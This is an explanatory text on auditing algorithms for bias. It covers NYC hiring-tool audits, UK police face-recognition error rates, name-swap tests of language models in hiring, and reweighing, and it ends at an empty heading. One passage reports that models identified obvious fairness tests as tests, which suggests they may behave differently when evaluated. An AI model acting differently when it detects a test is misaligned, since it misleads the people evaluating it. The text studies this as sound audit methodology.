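Even a system that treats two groups alike will rarely select exactly the same share of each. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people with selection rates p₁ and p₂, the usual 95 percent margin on the difference is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 1,000 people in each group and selection rates of 50 percent, the margin of error for the gap between the groups' rates is 4.4 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a gap of three points, but almost certainly not one of eight. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

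Audits are often least precise for the people with most reason to worry about discrimination, because the margin of error grows quickly when an auditor looks at combined groups. Suppose the applicants are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 50 of the women are Black and over 50 years old. The margin for comparing these 50 women with all the men is about 14 points. If the software selected 40 percent of the older Black women and 50 percent of the men, the auditor could not rule out chance. To study older Black women as precisely as women in general, the auditor would need 1,000 of them, which means about 20 times as many applicants.

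The four-fifths rule ignores sample size. If an employer selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the impact ratio is 0.75, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. With a million applicants in each group, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant but may be too small to matter. An audit should therefore report both the size of a gap and its margin of error.

Checking many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm if no real gaps exist. A stricter level reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss real gaps.

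### When nobody recorded race or age

Many organizations do not know their applicants' race, and US lenders generally may not ask about it except for mortgages. Auditors can estimate it instead. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and on places. For each race r,

P(r | surname, district) ∝ P(r | surname) × P(district | r)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and the applicant lives in a district that is home to one in 1,000 Black Americans and one in 4,000 White Americans. The applicant is then four times as likely to be Black as White, so the estimate is 80 percent Black and 20 percent White. Combining surname and address works less well for telling Black from White Americans than for identifying Hispanic or Asian Americans, because many Black and White families share surnames. An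 auditor can estimate age from graduation dates, but this fails for people who studied late.

Errors in guessing people's groups can make a gap in approval rates look smaller or larger. Suppose a bank approves 60 percent of 1,000 people in group A and 40 percent of 1,000 people in group B. If the method mislabels a random fifth of each group, the apparent rates are 56 and 44 percent, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. But the mistakes are rarely random. Suppose the bank approves 30 percent of the 600 people in group B who live in districts where most residents belong to that group, and 55 percent of the 400 who live in mixed districts. If the method labels those 400 as group A and everyone else correctly, the gap appears to be about 29 points.

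Using the probabilities as weights, instead of assigning each person to the most likely group, avoids some but not all of these errors. Asking a sample of applicants for their race and comparing the answers with the estimates shows how large the method's errors are. Regulators can also compare error rates between places. When US federal regulators banned a retailer from using face recognition in its stores for five years, they noted higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. This comparison doesn't require knowing any customer's race, but error rates can differ between stores for other reasons, such as camera quality.

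### What would have happened to the people refused

Even when an auditor knows everyone's group, a bank's records are not enough to compute error rates, because they do not show whether the people the bank refused would have repaid. To find out, the bank can approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and accept the extra defaults. It can also check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although the terms may have differed. If loan officers get cases at random, the auditor can compare strict officers with lenient ones to learn about the people whom only the lenient ones approved.

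An outcome test looks for discrimination by comparing results among only the people selected, but it can identify the wrong group as the one held to a higher standard. The reasoning is that if a bank holds group B to a higher standard, the group B applicants it approves should repay more often. Researchers have also applied the test to police searches, by comparing how often searches of different groups turn up drugs or weapons.

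Suppose half of group A's applicants have a 95 percent chance of repaying and half have a 70 percent chance. In group B, half have an 80 percent chance and half have a 72 percent chance. The bank approves everyone in group A, but only the 80 percent applicants in group B. This discriminates against group B, because the bank lends to group A applicants with a 70 percent chance of repaying and refuses group B applicants with a 72 percent chance. Yet 82.5 percent of its group A borrowers repay, compared with 80 percent of its group B borrowers, so the bank would appear to favor group B under the outcome test.

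Average repayment rates can hide discrimination, a problem called infra-marginality. Discrimination shows in how a bank treats the weakest applicants it still approves, but the average also includes people far above the approval threshold. If the bank holds group A to a lower standard, very safe borrowers in that group can raise its average and hide the difference. An auditor who has the bank's scores can compare outcomes just above each group's threshold. Without the scores, the auditor must estimate the thresholds with a statistical model, and the result depends on the model's assumptions about how risk varies within each group.

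### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was one of the first places to require observational audits of hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, allows employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

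For a tool that selects people, the auditor must report selection rates by sex, by race, and by the two combined. For a tool that scores people, the auditor must report the share of each group that scored above the median. Both kinds of audit must also include the impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

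The median can be a poor substitute for the threshold an employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

The required audits do not cover age or disability, nor do they measure whether a tool predicts job performance or makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and they often do so for Native Hawaiians and American Indians. This avoids reporting very unreliable numbers, but it means nobody checks how the tool treats these applicants.

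For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection and some employers overwrite old audits with new ones. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in comparisons by race or by race and sex together. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the law specifies.

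Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Audits of tools from the vendor HireVue at JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some of the same results. Another 16 percent of the reports used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records. One auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit could not measure how the tool treats people.

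Missing data was an even more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*a* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). Suppose the software advanced 100 of 200 known Black applicants and the best-treated group's rate is also 50 percent, giving a reported impact ratio of 1. If the race of another 100 applicants is unknown, the true ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33.

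On this calculation, 70 percent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because it assumes that all the missing applicants belong to the group being examined. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. One vendor nevertheless declared that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

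Few employers seem to publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues found them for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98 percent use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. In an earlier study, Wright and colleagues found only 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They called the situation "null compliance" because employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law covers their software that a missing audit does not prove a violation.

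In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the responsible city agency had enforced New York City's law on AI hiring tools from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the agency handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In a statement reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller's office said the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted a bias audit, so employers that ignore the law entirely are the hardest to catch. The agency has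 promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, and the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Error rates in face recognition

Face recognition is easier to audit in one respect, because a tester can recruit people whose identities are known and check every answer. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on a related task, classifying the gender of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The three products misclassified about 21 to 35 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

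That result is no longer current, but differences remain in software that identifies people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that demographic disparities persisted in the institute's September 2026 results.

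British police use face recognition to search for an unknown suspect among about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The program, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, scores how similar the suspect's picture is to each photograph and returns a list of the closest matches above a threshold. Police forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published in December alongside an independent test of the program.

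The test itself, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used photographs of 401 people from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches the right person was in the database, and the program ranked that person first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the person was absent, so any match above the threshold was a false positive. The results depended heavily on the threshold:

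| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | False positives, White men | False positives, White women | False positives, Black men | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

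At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5 percent for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for White people. Nearly all the false positives among Black people came from searches for women, which a breakdown by race alone would have concealed. Press reports said that the program produced false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for White women. The gap is real, but the multiple is very uncertain, because the rate for White women appears to be based on a single false match. The rate for Black women is also uncertain, because the test included only 60 of them, with about ten searches each, and mistakes tend to recur for the same face. The laboratory's standard error of 2.6 percentage points implies a range of roughly 5 to 15 percent for Black women. Treating every search as a separate person would have made the estimate look about twice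 as precise.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but exposed a different gap. The program found the right person in 98 percent of searches for Asian people, 91 percent for White people and 87 percent for Black people (83 percent for Black men). No threshold in the table gives both equal error rates and the fewest missed suspects.

A false positive harms someone in the database who looks like the suspect and is usually of the same sex and ethnicity. Who is falsely matched therefore also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 percent of the top false matches when the National Physical Laboratory gave every group equal weight, but 9 percent when it weighted the searches by arrest numbers, because police arrest far more men. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the searches can matter more than the program's own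 bias.

None of these percentages applies directly to police work. The database that police use is about 100 times as large as the one in the test, which gives the program many more chances to find a lookalike. Police also search with stills from security cameras and doorbells, while most of the test photographs were clear.

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The chiefs raised the threshold to reduce it, then reversed the decision the next month after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 percent. That drop includes correct and false matches, so it does not show how many useful leads the police lost. The Home Office would not disclose the current threshold, but said the program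 finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, the program reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the false positive rates are unequal.

Outsiders could not have checked any of this in the meantime. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only about a week before its statement of December 5, 2025, and called it disappointing that nobody had told it earlier. The version tested was also out of date, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly reduced bias.

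The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and says that police can use it at settings with no significant demographic variation. Some variation could still remain at those settings. In the Cognitec test, the gap at 0.85 was also not statistically significant, but 1.2 percent of searches for absent Black women still returned a false match. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Inspectors also found officers searching with pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, for which the laboratory's error rates offer little guidance.

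## Testing language models with matched applicants

Records of real decisions rarely show whether a system rejected a woman because of her gender or because of something else in her file. A paired test can separate the two by using matched applications that differ only in a sign of a protected attribute, usually the name. Over enough pairs, a consistent difference in outcomes can only come from that sign. Economists developed the method to study employers, and researchers now use it on the language models that read and rank résumés. In some tests, the model favors White applicants or men. In others, it favors Black applicants or women, and in others researchers find no difference.

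### Experiments on employers

In early versions of the method, researchers sent pairs of actors to job interviews. But no two actors match exactly, and the actors knew the purpose of the study, which could affect how they behaved. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) instead sent nearly 5,000 paper résumés, with names assigned at random, in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. To pick the names, they searched Massachusetts birth records for first names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the birth records, because many of the people they asked did not see them that way.

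Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. A White name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé also raised callbacks by nearly 30 percent for White applicants, but by less for Black applicants.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) provides the best human baseline for today's tests. The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, with four Black–White pairs for each job. Employers contacted 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women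 did equally well on average, but only because companies that favored men offset those that favored women.

An applicant who faces bias at one company can apply to another. But if many companies screen with the same language model, she faces the same bias at all of them, so the model could do more harm than human recruiters even if its bias is no larger than theirs on average.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

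Suppose a model reads 100 pairs of applications. It advances both applicants in 60 pairs and rejects both in 30. In 7 pairs it advances only the White applicant, and in 3 only the Black applicant. The gap in advancement rates is 4 percentage points, and it comes entirely from the last 10 pairs, which statisticians call discordant. If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. Ten tosses split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

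McNemar's test applies the same reasoning to larger numbers. With b discordant pairs in favor of White applicants and c in favor of Black applicants,

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. Here the value is 3²/10, or 0.9.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models with 24,024 Black–White pairs each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 advanced only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. White applicants' advancement rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher (510/24,024), and chance is not a plausible explanation (χ² ≈ 186).

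Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If a share d of n pairs is discordant, the 95 percent margin on a small gap is roughly

1.96 × √(d/n)

For GPT-3.5, d was 5.8 percent and the margin was 0.3 points. If the researchers had compared two unrelated groups of the same size, with half of each group advancing, the margin would have been 0.9 points. They would have needed almost nine times as many applications to reduce it to 0.3.

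The number of discordant pairs is worth reporting even when the gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had 3,643 of them, or 15 percent of all pairs. Roughly 2,180 favored the Black applicant and 1,460 the White one, so most of them canceled out, leaving a gap of 3.01 points. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name is not helped when someone in the other group loses one too. Some of these reversals may be random, however, because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time.

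### Results that point in different directions

Gao and colleagues closely followed the design of the 108-company experiment. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and wrote pairs of profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender. Each model saw one posting and one profile at a time, and was told to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone screen. The table shows six of the models. A positive number means that the model advanced more White applicants or more men.

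| Model | White minus Black, percentage points | Men minus women, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no significant gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favored White applicants and the only one that significantly favored men. Gao and colleagues describe its racial gap as larger than that of human employers, which they put at 1.6 points. But the headline figure for employers from Kline and colleagues is 2.1 points, which GPT-3.5 roughly matched. Seven of the 13 later models favored Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and these results remained significant after correction for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favored women.

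Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no evidence of discrimination in newer models. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 emergency-room cases, each with 40 names. The models rated each applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models shortlisted 56 percent of applicants overall, and the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero.

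The null result is stronger for hiring than for lending or emergency care. In hiring, extra data ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest racial penalty in an earlier test. In lending and emergency care, the test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White ones on the 1-to-5 scale. The difference was not statistically significant after correction, but four of the five models rated Black applicants higher, so a slight advantage for them in ratings remains possible.

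Salary estimates, by contrast, favored men in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned each of 2,484 résumés into twelve versions, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The models included GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since retired, and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the newest systems.

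The male and female versions also differed in title and pronoun, and the researchers had added stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To find out which of these differences mattered, they put male names on the female descriptions, and the reverse, for 300 résumés. In the recruiter role, a male name, title and pronoun raised the estimate by $911 to $1,208 in three of the four models still available. In the expert role, they raised it in only one. The male descriptions raised the estimate in every case. Where the name, title and pronoun had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

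The part of the difference due to wording still matters to applicants. If women describe themselves as empathetic more often than men do, a model that offers less to applicants who use that word will offer women less on average, even if it ignores their names.

### Why the verdicts differ

The age of the model explains some of the conflict. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap went from 2.12 points in favor of White applicants in GPT-3.5 to 0.61 points in favor of Black applicants in GPT-4o-mini and nearly zero in GPT-5.4-mini. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training against bias first overshot and then improved. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine anyone's training. Size may also matter. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favor of Black applicants, while the much bigger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had no significant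 gap.

Model age cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers have reached opposite conclusions about GPT-3.5 alone. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had it score about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100. Women scored higher than comparable White men, and Black men scored lower. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, Black women's chance of a job would be 1.7 percentage points higher than White men's, White women's 1.4 points higher, and Black men's 1.4 points lower. A comparison by race alone would have missed most of this, since the advantage for Black women largely offset the penalty for Black men. Yet GPT-3.5 favored men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no, and it gave men higher salaries when Keita and colleagues asked it for a salary. The different questions may explain the conflicting results,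 but the three teams also used different résumés and possibly different versions of the model. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) used one set of methods and still found that the direction of the bias depended on the question. Two models preferred women when choosing among candidates, then assigned them lower salaries than equally qualified men.

An audit can also find bias in a different direction depending on whether the model rates applicants one at a time or compares them side by side. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested this with 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When 14 models rated each appeal from 1 to 5, appeals under Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those under White names, with smaller advantages for Hispanic and Asian names. When the same models ranked the appeals, the advantage for Black names disappeared, and Asian names placed 0.067 positions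 behind White names.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency care, and did not find it. However, they let the models rank applicants as equal, which could have removed differences that a forced order produces. When they ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models, both effects were in the same direction as in Lukk's results, but neither was statistically significant. The reversal may depend on something about the appeals.

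When a model compares applicants, the order in which they are listed also affects the result. In the rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic difference they measured in ranking. The two estimates are too imprecise to say for certain that listing order matters more. Even so, a tester who always listed the White applicant first could mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

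The measured gap may depend on how obvious the test is. Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among several people. In some prompts, the appeals were identical except for the names, and most models split the money equally every time. In others, each person had a different story, and the names rotated across stories from prompt to prompt, so the effect of race could be measured across the whole set but no single prompt looked like a test. Equal splits almost vanished, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the gender gap rose from $25 to $102. The true increases are probably smaller, because these figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction. Random variation therefore pushes them up, especially when the stories differ and amounts vary more. The reason people gave for needing money mattered far more than their names. People who had lost out through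 no fault of their own received $469 more than people whose own choices had caused the problem.

The models may have ranked matched applicants equally because they recognized the test. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what it was for. The models described the obvious comparisons as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time, and the disguised ones 2 percent of the time. But they also gave equal ranks to every set of applicants who differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so they may have ranked applicants equally simply because the files were otherwise identical. Identical files and an obvious test always occurred together, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. It does show that a tie in an obvious test is weak evidence about what a model does with real applicants, whose files always differ.

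The models' answers also depended on how the researchers asked about the purpose. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the models picked "fairness test" for 70 percent of the disguised sets, but also for 74 percent of sets with no demographic contrast. Including the right answer in a list can therefore make a model appear to have recognized a test when it has not.

Karvonen and Marks found that bias returned when they added ordinary company context to a hiring prompt. The wording of the job advertisement may also affect results. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the advertisement in tests of six models and stated each candidate's gender or race outright. Advertisements full of words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and phrases such as "seamless cultural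 fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not White. The job titles in the gender test changed along with the wording, so that result partly reflects which jobs the models associated with women. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones. Still, a tester who uses only one neutral advertisement could miss a bias that appears with an employer's own advertisements.

Finally, a name is a weak sign of group membership. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group in a sample of their résumés. Using clues such as languages and memberships as well as names, the models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants almost every time, but Native American applicants only 48 percent of the time and White applicants 8 percent. For White applicants, they mostly answered that the group was unclear. A test meant to compare White and Black applicants may thus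 be closer to comparing applicants of unknown race with recognizably Black ones. Names also suggest class and nationality, and a model that doesn't detect the applicant's group will pass the test whatever its biases.

### What name swaps miss

Stronger or different signs of identity can change the result, as the title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) states. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) describes a test with three versions of each case. One states the person's group directly, one hides it in a puzzle, and one suggests it through a name. The study found no established list of non-binary first names that also signal race for every group the test was meant to include, so it used names that are unisex within each culture.

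Age is difficult to test because it affects the rest of the résumé. Kline and colleagues varied the year of high school graduation and found that employers contacted applicants over 40 less often, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. But a 55-year-old with the same ten years of experience as a 32-year-old has either a late start or a long gap, and a reader may react to that instead of to age. Giving the older applicant a full career would avoid this but make the applicants unequal in experience.

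In an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote résumés and then scored them. It made the women younger than the men and gave them 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. Scores rose with age for both sexes, but they rose faster for men by about 0.04 points per year on a 100-point scale, or one point over 25 years. Young women scored higher than young men. The experiment shows how hard it is to isolate age. It was not a paired test, because the older applicants also had different careers, and their scores may simply reflect experience. Still, separate tests of age and gender would have missed that scores rose more with age for men than for women.

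To test for disability discrimination, testers add an item related to disability to the résumé. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Glazko and colleagues in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed disability-related awards, even though an award should count in an applicant's favor. They also cite a review of field experiments in which human employers discriminated against disabled and older candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. Researchers testing language models have paid these groups comparatively little attention.

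Swapping names can't detect bias against a dialect, because both applicants submit the same text. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models statements in African American English and their equivalents in standard English. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, yet their responses were positive when they were asked directly about African Americans. According to Lukk's summary, training on human feedback appeared to widen the difference between these positive responses and the hidden bias. An employer could therefore find no racial gap when swapping names and still have a model that marks down Black applicants for the way they write a cover letter.

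Wording that acts as a proxy for demographic identity also complicates paired tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine models in which the wording of anonymized résumés still revealed demographic identity. If a résumé already reads as a man's, putting a woman's name on it creates a mixed signal, which may weaken the measured effect.

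### Whether the model picks qualified people

A paired test compares two applicants with the same qualifications, so it cannot show whether a model selects better-qualified people. A program that advances everyone passes every such test, and so does one that advances only applicants whose résumés have an even number of words. The test also misses disparate impact, because a neutral rule, such as a penalty for employment gaps, treats both members of every pair alike. Amazon's résumé tool, which penalized the word "women's", could have passed a test in which both résumés listed the same clubs.

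In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested language models' judgment by varying qualifications and names separately. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs, each with a known set of required and preferred qualifications, and had 15 specialists check which version of a résumé should rank higher. Four models judged the résumés in six formats, including a pass or fail, a numerical score, and a choice between two candidates. Scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers, which are the same for any two people on the same side of the threshold. Choices between two candidates depended on which résumé came first. The researchers found little or no bias from names that signaled race or ethnicity, or from Indian surnames associated with caste.

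A model can also give the same qualification different weight depending on who has it. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented freelancer profiles against 16 project descriptions. The profiles covered every combination of skills, experience, daily rate, reputation and name, so the researchers could calculate how much each factor affected the score. A simple weighted sum explained 90 percent of the variation in scores. Profiles were penalized most for lacking experience or previous work on the platform, while the names of European women and Arab men made little difference on average. But the weights on qualifications differed between the groups, much as a better résumé had helped White applicants more in Boston and Chicago.

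An average gap of zero can hide serious discrimination. Suppose strong candidates score 9 with a European name and 8 with an Arabic one, while weak candidates score 4 and 5. With equal numbers of strong and weak candidates, both groups average 6.5, but an employer who interviews everyone above 8.5 will interview only candidates with European names. Testers can detect this by comparing matched pairs at several levels of qualification and checking the gap near the employer's actual threshold.

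### What a defensible test includes

The test has to cover the system as the employer runs it, with the same model version, instructions, type of output and threshold. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that passing in one format does not show that a model would pass in others. If recruiters see a ranked list, a test of individual scores is not enough. Real job advertisements and varied applications make the test harder for the model to recognize and closer to the work it will do.

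Each group needs many names, and people should confirm beforehand that the names suggest the intended group. Every name should appear on every application and in every position equally often. Small departures from this can make a model look biased when it isn't. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions on a subset of the data, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 rating points, but the two groups had received different applications. The effect shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications. Other signs of identity, such as graduation dates, disability-related awards and dialect, need separate tests.

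Two kinds of control show whether the method works. In a placebo test, the tester compares applicants from the same group under arbitrary labels and should find no gap. Repeating identical prompts also shows how much the answers vary by chance. In a planted-disparity test, the tester lowers one group's results by a known amount and checks that the analysis finds the difference. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a difference of 0.50 in their emergency-care rankings and recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.10, they recovered 0.08, but the margin of error included zero, so their test could miss real effects of that size.

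The tester should decide in advance which comparison is the main one, adjust for making the others, and state the smallest gap that would matter. A finding of "no significant difference" means little if the margin of error is wider than that gap. By the formula above, if 5 percent of pairs are discordant, measuring the gap to within half a percentage point takes about 7,700 independent pairs. Reusing a dozen résumés under many names does not provide that many independent pairs, because the results may depend on those particular résumés.

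The report should give the number of discordant pairs in each direction, the gap with its margin of error, and the results for combined groups such as Black women. It should also show that better-qualified applicants get better results in every group, and include selection rates from real applicants alongside these figures. Since the gap in OpenAI's models changed direction from one generation to the next, the employer needs to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

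## Reducing bias in scoring and prediction systems

Once an audit or a paired test has found a gap, developers can try to close it at three stages. Before training, they can change the target or the data. During training, they can require the learning program to meet a fairness standard as well as predict accurately. After training, they can keep the model unchanged and alter how its scores become decisions. These options are usually called pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing (*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds*, 2023).

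### Changing the target, the data or the weights

Predicting a better target can remove bias that later adjustments cannot, as it did for the health-care program that predicted costs. Methods that equalize error rates would not have helped much, because they count errors against the recorded label, in this case cost, and the program already predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

Better data helps when a model has too little information about a group. In the loan example, the bank approves 120 people in group B who would default and refuses 80 who would repay. Records of rent payments might let it correct some of both mistakes. In *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from the Dutch statistics office CBS, a researcher concluded that the trade-off between group fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the initial dataset. But better predictions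 do not necessarily bring approval rates closer together. Because the base rates differ, even perfect predictions would give the bank an impact ratio of 400/600, or 0.67, lower than the 0.79 it has now.

A bank that cannot get better data can change how much each record counts in training. Reweighing, a method that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, gives each record a weight based on its group *a* and its outcome *y*:

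w(a, y) = P(a)P(y) / P(a, y)

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. In the loan example, half of the 2,000 applicants are in group A and half of all applicants would repay, so repayers in group A would make up 25 percent of the records if group and repayment were unrelated. They actually make up 30 percent, so each one gets a weight of 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83.

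| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Group A, would default | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Group B, would repay | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Group B, would default | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |

In the weighted data, half of each group repays, so an applicant's group alone no longer helps predict repayment. Approval rates can still differ between the groups. Suppose repayers in group A have similar incomes and debts to repayers in group B, and the same is true of defaulters. A model trained on the weighted records could still approve 80 percent of the repayers and 20 percent of the defaulters in each group. The bank would then approve 560 people from group A and 440 from group B, as before.

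### Training under a fairness constraint

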